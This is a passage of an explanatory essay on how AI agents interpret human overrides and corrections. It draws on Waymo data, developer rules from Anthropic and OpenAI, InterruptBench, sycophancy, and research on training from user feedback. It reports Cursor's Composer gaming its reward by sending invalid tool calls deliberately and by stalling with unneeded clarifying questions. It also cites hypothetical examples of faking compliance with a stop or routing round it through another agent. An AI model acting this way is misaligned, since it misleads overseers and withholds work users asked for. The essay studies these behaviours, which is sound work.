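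So takeovers hardly ever prevented a collision, but this doesn't mean that over 99.9% of them were mistakes. Waymo says that only a tiny fraction happened for safety reasons. An operator may also have had good reason to take over when a crash was unlikely, for example if the car was blocking traffic. Even a small risk can justify a stop if a mistake would do enough harm, as with deleting a folder.

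The simulation's accuracy depends on how well it predicts other people's behavior. Waymo used a single predicted response for each situation, although real drivers differ in how fast they react, and it calls the results "informative, but not definitive". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that neither simulation nor real driving alone is enough to decide whether a car is ready. The company was also testing its own product with its own models. For a file-deleting agent, a replay could be more reliable, because a copied folder doesn't react to being deleted. But the replay would show only which files the agent would have deleted, and somebody would still have to decide whether the overseer needed them.

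California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules drop disengagement reports, which the department says gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The rules also cover collisions, miles driven, vehicles that get stuck and hard braking, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. In the version the department described in February, hard braking meant decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second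 of speed, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Hard braking and collisions are easier to compare because they don't depend on how nervous the operator was. Counting takeovers caused by system failures still requires somebody to judge why each one happened. If a car misreads another driver's intentions while all its equipment is working, it may not be obvious whether the operator's takeover counts as a response to a system failure.

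### Estimating an overseer's accuracy

To estimate how often an overseer stops bad actions and how often she stops good ones, an audit has to review a sample of the actions she allowed as well as the ones she stopped. Suppose she stops 22 of 100 deletions, and a review finds that 18 of the 22 were bad. If 2 of the 78 deletions she allowed were also bad, she caught 90% of the bad ones. If 18 of the 78 were bad, she caught only half.

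Measuring one person's accuracy also takes many cases. If an overseer's stops are right 82% of the time, a review of 20 stops will typically find that between 13 and 19 (65% to 95%) were right. The judges had about 610 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still found most individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge. Few people will override an agent that many times.

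The researchers partly overcame this by pulling each judge's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the data were noisy. Estimates from the first half of a judge's cases then helped predict how the judge did in the second half. A judge they expected to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse on top of the general trend. An agent could similarly start from the average for comparable overseers and adjust that estimate as it learns about its own.

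An agent should estimate how often overrides are right separately for each kind of decision. If it pooled equal numbers of overridden allergy and kidney alerts, it would conclude that 52% of overrides are right, when the rate is 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for kidney alerts. Likewise, an overseer's record with duplicate photographs may be a poor guide to her judgement about old accounts.

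## What language-model agents are told and trained to conclude

A language-model agent's response to an override depends partly on the rules its developer writes about being stopped, and partly on how the model interprets the user's words and actions during the session. If the developer later trains the model on many such sessions, the model also learns an interpretation of overrides, possibly one that nobody chose.

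### The developers' written rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses the text in training. OpenAI published the current version of its counterpart, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, but must stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

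Both companies want their models to comply with a stop. Under the constitution, Claude should not use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to prevent an appropriate person from stopping its action or pausing the model. For example, it should not report that it has stopped while the deletion continues in the background. OpenAI wants its models to help actively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a new section of the Spec under which models should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down.

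Neither rule requires the model to agree with the person. Claude may object strongly through legitimate channels, and OpenAI wants its models to flag their disagreements. Objecting would have little point if an override always proved the agent wrong, so both texts separate compliance from belief. OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, which settles whose instructions apply, even when some people would disagree with the result.

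The constitution gives Claude more freedom to refuse a task than to resist being stopped. Claude may decline to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would. If the overseer stopped the deletion and told Claude to alter the accounts to cheat her business partner, Claude could refuse to alter them, but it could not go ahead with the deletion. Claude also has to refuse openly. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is holding back. So if a user rejects an agent's plan in favor of her own, the agent may not carry out hers badly and imply that it did its best.

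OpenAI's Spec also has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, models should use such context but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. For example, if a user stopped an agent from deleting her accounts last month and now asks for a clean-up, the agent could check whether the clean-up would delete those accounts, but it should not conclude that she dislikes all deletions.

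In the Spec, OpenAI also warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may consider how the user would respond to relevant information, and show it to her, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. So an agent that thinks its overseer stopped it because she didn't know about the second copies can show her where they are, but it can't delete the folder on the grounds that she would have agreed.

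Another new rule is that models should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Under this rule, once the agent has been stopped, it should not empty the recycle bin instead or ask a second agent to delete the folder.

Together, OpenAI's rules come closest to treating an override as meaning only "not this". The agent may suspect that the overseer was unsure or mistaken, but it can act on that suspicion only by telling her. The constitution's rule about stopping covers only conduct, so it allows any of the readings as long as Claude complies. Neither text guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

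### Corrections in the middle of a task

*When Users Change Their Mind* tests what agents do with a correction that arrives while they are working. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service, all with answers that a program can check. The test works like this:

1. A language model rewrites each request so that it lacks a necessary detail, contains a mistake or includes an unwanted condition. It also writes the message in which the user puts this right.
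2. The researchers check by hand that the agent needs the message to solve the task.
3. An agent carries out the flawed request to the end, which shows how many actions it takes.
4. The researchers replay the run, insert the user's message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from there.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest of the six 2025 models tested, and Mistral Large 3 was the weakest. The table shows the share of tasks each completed with and without the user's message.

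| What the user does | Opus, with message | Opus, without | Mistral, with message | Mistral, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a missing detail | 55% | 13% | 22% | 8% |
| Revises a mistake | 54% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Retracts a condition | 52% | 30% | 19% | 13% |

Both models clearly used the messages, but even Opus failed at almost half of the tasks. The benchmark compares agents that receive the correction with agents that never do, but not with agents that had the complete request from the start, so some failures may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption. Current models may also do better than those of 2025.

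Most agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the message. Agents that failed a task both with and without the message tended to write more after the interruption. In the test with added details, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 2,600 extra tokens (words or parts of words) on such tasks. Interruptions rarely did harm. In the same test, each model failed between one and five tasks that it had completed without the message.

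An agent can accept a correction but fail to act on it. When the user who wanted walking and driving times changed the starting point, the agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the map's search form, and then report times for the wrong route. In the folder example, the agent would be making the same mistake if it promised to keep the accounts but left them on the list its deletion program is working through. To comply with a correction, an agent has to find and change everything it has already set up on the old assumption.

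In a further test, each request had three flaws, and the user sent up to three corrections. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no corrections, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with all three. DeepSeek V3.1 did slightly worse with three corrections than with two. The researchers take this as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is only one task.

InterruptBench measures only what a model does within a session, because the test doesn't change the model itself. It also leaves out the hardest part of interpreting an override, which is working out what a bare stop means, because every message specifies what to change. Every message is also correct, which gives an advantage to an agent that believes whatever the user says.

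### When the correction is wrong

Language models can abandon a correct answer just because a user disputes it, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. A model that does this treats an objection as proof of an error.

Suppose an agent tells its overseer that every file in the folder has a second copy, and such reports are right 95% of the time. She answers, "No, that's the only copy." Assume that she objects to 90% of wrong reports and, because she misremembers, to 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 reports, she will object to 45 of the 50 that are wrong and 95 of the 950 that are correct. So when she objects, the report is still correct 68% of the time. An agent that apologised and withdrew its report would usually replace a true statement with a false one.

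If she repeats the objection more firmly, it may add very little, because someone who misremembers where her files are will probably still misremember a minute later. New information would add more, such as her saying that she wiped the backup drive last week.

None of this entitles the agent to delete the folder. The overseer decides what happens to her files, but whether a second copy exists is a question of fact. The agent should leave the folder alone, check again, and tell her what it found. If it defers to her about whether the copy exists as well as about what to do, she loses the information she would need to change her mind. OpenAI's rules seem to call for the same approach, since models should obey corrections but voice disagreement. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also mention an August update to the Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

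A fair test of sycophancy has to include objections to both wrong and correct answers. If all the first answers were correct, a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, although it would be useless to a user who had found a real mistake. The test should also include objections with and without reasons, because a model ought to respond more to a good reason than to insistence.

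### Predicting the next override

An agent could also learn to anticipate overrides. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 20 people each did 20 tasks with a web agent that they could pause or take over from at any time. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, and the participants chose the rest themselves. The researchers recorded how often each person stepped in, how much of the work they did, how late they stepped in, and whether they handed control back. From these measures, they sorted the participants into four groups:

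- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, did a lot of the work and sometimes returned control.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and briefly, and usually returned control.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

The same override can therefore mean different things from different people. When a collaborative user takes over, she is probably making a small correction and expects the agent to continue. When a takeover user does so, the agent's part in the task is probably over, and she may be finishing the job instead of correcting it. Some participants realised only while watching the agent that they had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, so the agent's choice had been reasonable until then.

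The researchers next trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. They left out the hands-off group because it provided no interventions to predict. The best model, based on Google's Gemma 27B, was correct for 85% of the steps in the test data, compared with 24% before training. However, users stepped in at only about 15% of the steps, so always predicting that the user won't step in would also be correct about 85% of the time.

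A better measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model predicts most of the real interventions and most of its predictions of an intervention are right. The trained model scored 0.30, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29 without special training, and a rule that predicts an intervention at every step scored 0.26. The test had 251 steps, fewer than 40 of them with interventions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. An agent with a score around 0.30 would miss most interventions or be wrong most of the times it predicted one, and possibly both.

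Further training a model on one group of users usually gave the best predictions of when that group would intervene. For the takeover group, though, a model trained on hands-on users did better. The takeover data contained only 11 interventions, so there was little to learn from.

In a live test, the researchers gave a web agent these predictions and had it ask the user only when it expected her to step in. Sixteen people rated it on questions such as whether it matched their preferences and saved them time, and their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those the original study's participants had given the earlier agent. The result is encouraging but weak, because only four of the 16 had used both versions and nobody compared the two side by side.

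Here training does draw on many overrides, but the model learns only to predict when users will step in. Its training data record whether the user intervened, without a verdict on the agent's action. A user who takes over to solve a captcha counts the same as one who stops a wrong purchase. The agent can use a good prediction to decide when to ask about a folder, but not to judge whether deleting the folder would be bad.

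### Learning from what users write next

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to train a model on ordinary conversations, without ratings or a separate judge. It relies on the model's ability to improve an answer once it has seen the user's reply:

1. The model answers a request, and the user writes another message.
2. The researchers show the model the same request again, this time with the user's later message and an instruction to use it as guidance.
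3. They calculate how likely the model now is to produce each token of its original answer.
4. Training makes tokens that have become less likely rarer in future answers, and tokens that have become more likely more common.

For each token, the size and direction of the change depend on

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation so far, o is the user's later message, y_i is the token, y_{<i} is the part of the answer before it, and π is the probability that the model gives to the token. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "yes" and then adds that water is wet, and the user complains. Suppose the model originally gave a probability of 60% to carrying on after "yes", and gives it 6% once it has seen the complaint. A is then log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training discourages the extra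 words. It can leave the "yes" alone, because the user had no objection to it.

This makes the method more precise than a penalty on the whole answer. If a user objected to one folder on a list of thirty, the method could in principle discourage that one choice and leave the other 29 unchanged.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. The conversations came from a collection that keeps roughly 3% of a larger set, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints or requests for changes. As a check, the researchers also trained one model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. The table shows that model's scores; higher is better.

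| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations, and they didn't come from imitating the recorded answers. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to copy those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas training it on the users' replies raised the score to 46.1. Unlike InterruptBench, these tests measure how training on many corrections affects the model's answers to new requests, before anyone has objected.

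The researchers also let models adapt to one user at a time, with another language model playing the user. For a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But these users had steady preferences that applied to every answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can recognise an objection that applies to only one case. In another example, a user asks for a more formal email, and training discourages words such as "hey". The researchers expect the model to write more formal work emails for her in future, which would be a mistake if she only wanted to be careful with this one recipient.

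The model's probabilities hardly changed when the user's next message was on an unrelated subject, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email. When they did change, the effect was sometimes slightly positive, so the method occasionally treats a change of subject as mild approval. But a user might change the subject because they have given up on the email, as well as because they are happy with it.

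The method's weakness is that the model learns from its own interpretation of the user's message. If the overseer wrongly insists that a folder holds the only copy, a sycophantic model will become less sure of its correct report when it reads her message. Training then makes it less likely to give such reports, even to people who would not have objected. A model that stands by its report after reading the objection would learn little from it, so the method works best with models that already interpret objections well.

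Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about users and the model, their method improves answers by the user's own standard. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the instruction that accompanies the user's later message, so that the model could allow for things such as users' mistakes.

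### Fewer complaints without better work

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on live users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the process. The company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it for new faults before releasing the update. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

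When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the new training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and waiting times by 10.3%. Users also object to slow agents, so some of the drop in dissatisfied replies may have come from shorter waits rather than better code.

The model also learned two ways to avoid negative reactions without doing better work. One was to send invalid requests to its tools, which it uses for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid request, so Composer learned to send one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

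The other case is subtler because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose anything for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −2 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 60% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the model does better to ask, even if the request was clear, and to ask again if the answer doesn't make the edit any safer.

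Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. They might have missed it if they had tracked only complaints, since a model that attempts only safe edits would get fewer dissatisfied replies and users would keep more of its edits.

Restraint can also be an improvement. Cursor had earlier used people's responses to code suggestions to train Tab, the model that makes those suggestions as a user types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people didn't want. With Composer, the missing edits could include work that users had asked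 for. To tell useful restraint from avoidance, a developer has to count both the good work a model still does and the objections it receives.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need the work done will notice when it isn't. They add that each attempt to cheat exposes a flaw in the reward, as a bug report would. That is true once someone notices the attempt, but until then training keeps strengthening the habit of cheating.

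They expect agents to work for longer on their own, so feedback will come less often and will be about a finished result. A user can judge a finished result more easily than a single edit, but an objection to several hours' work is harder to trace to a particular action.
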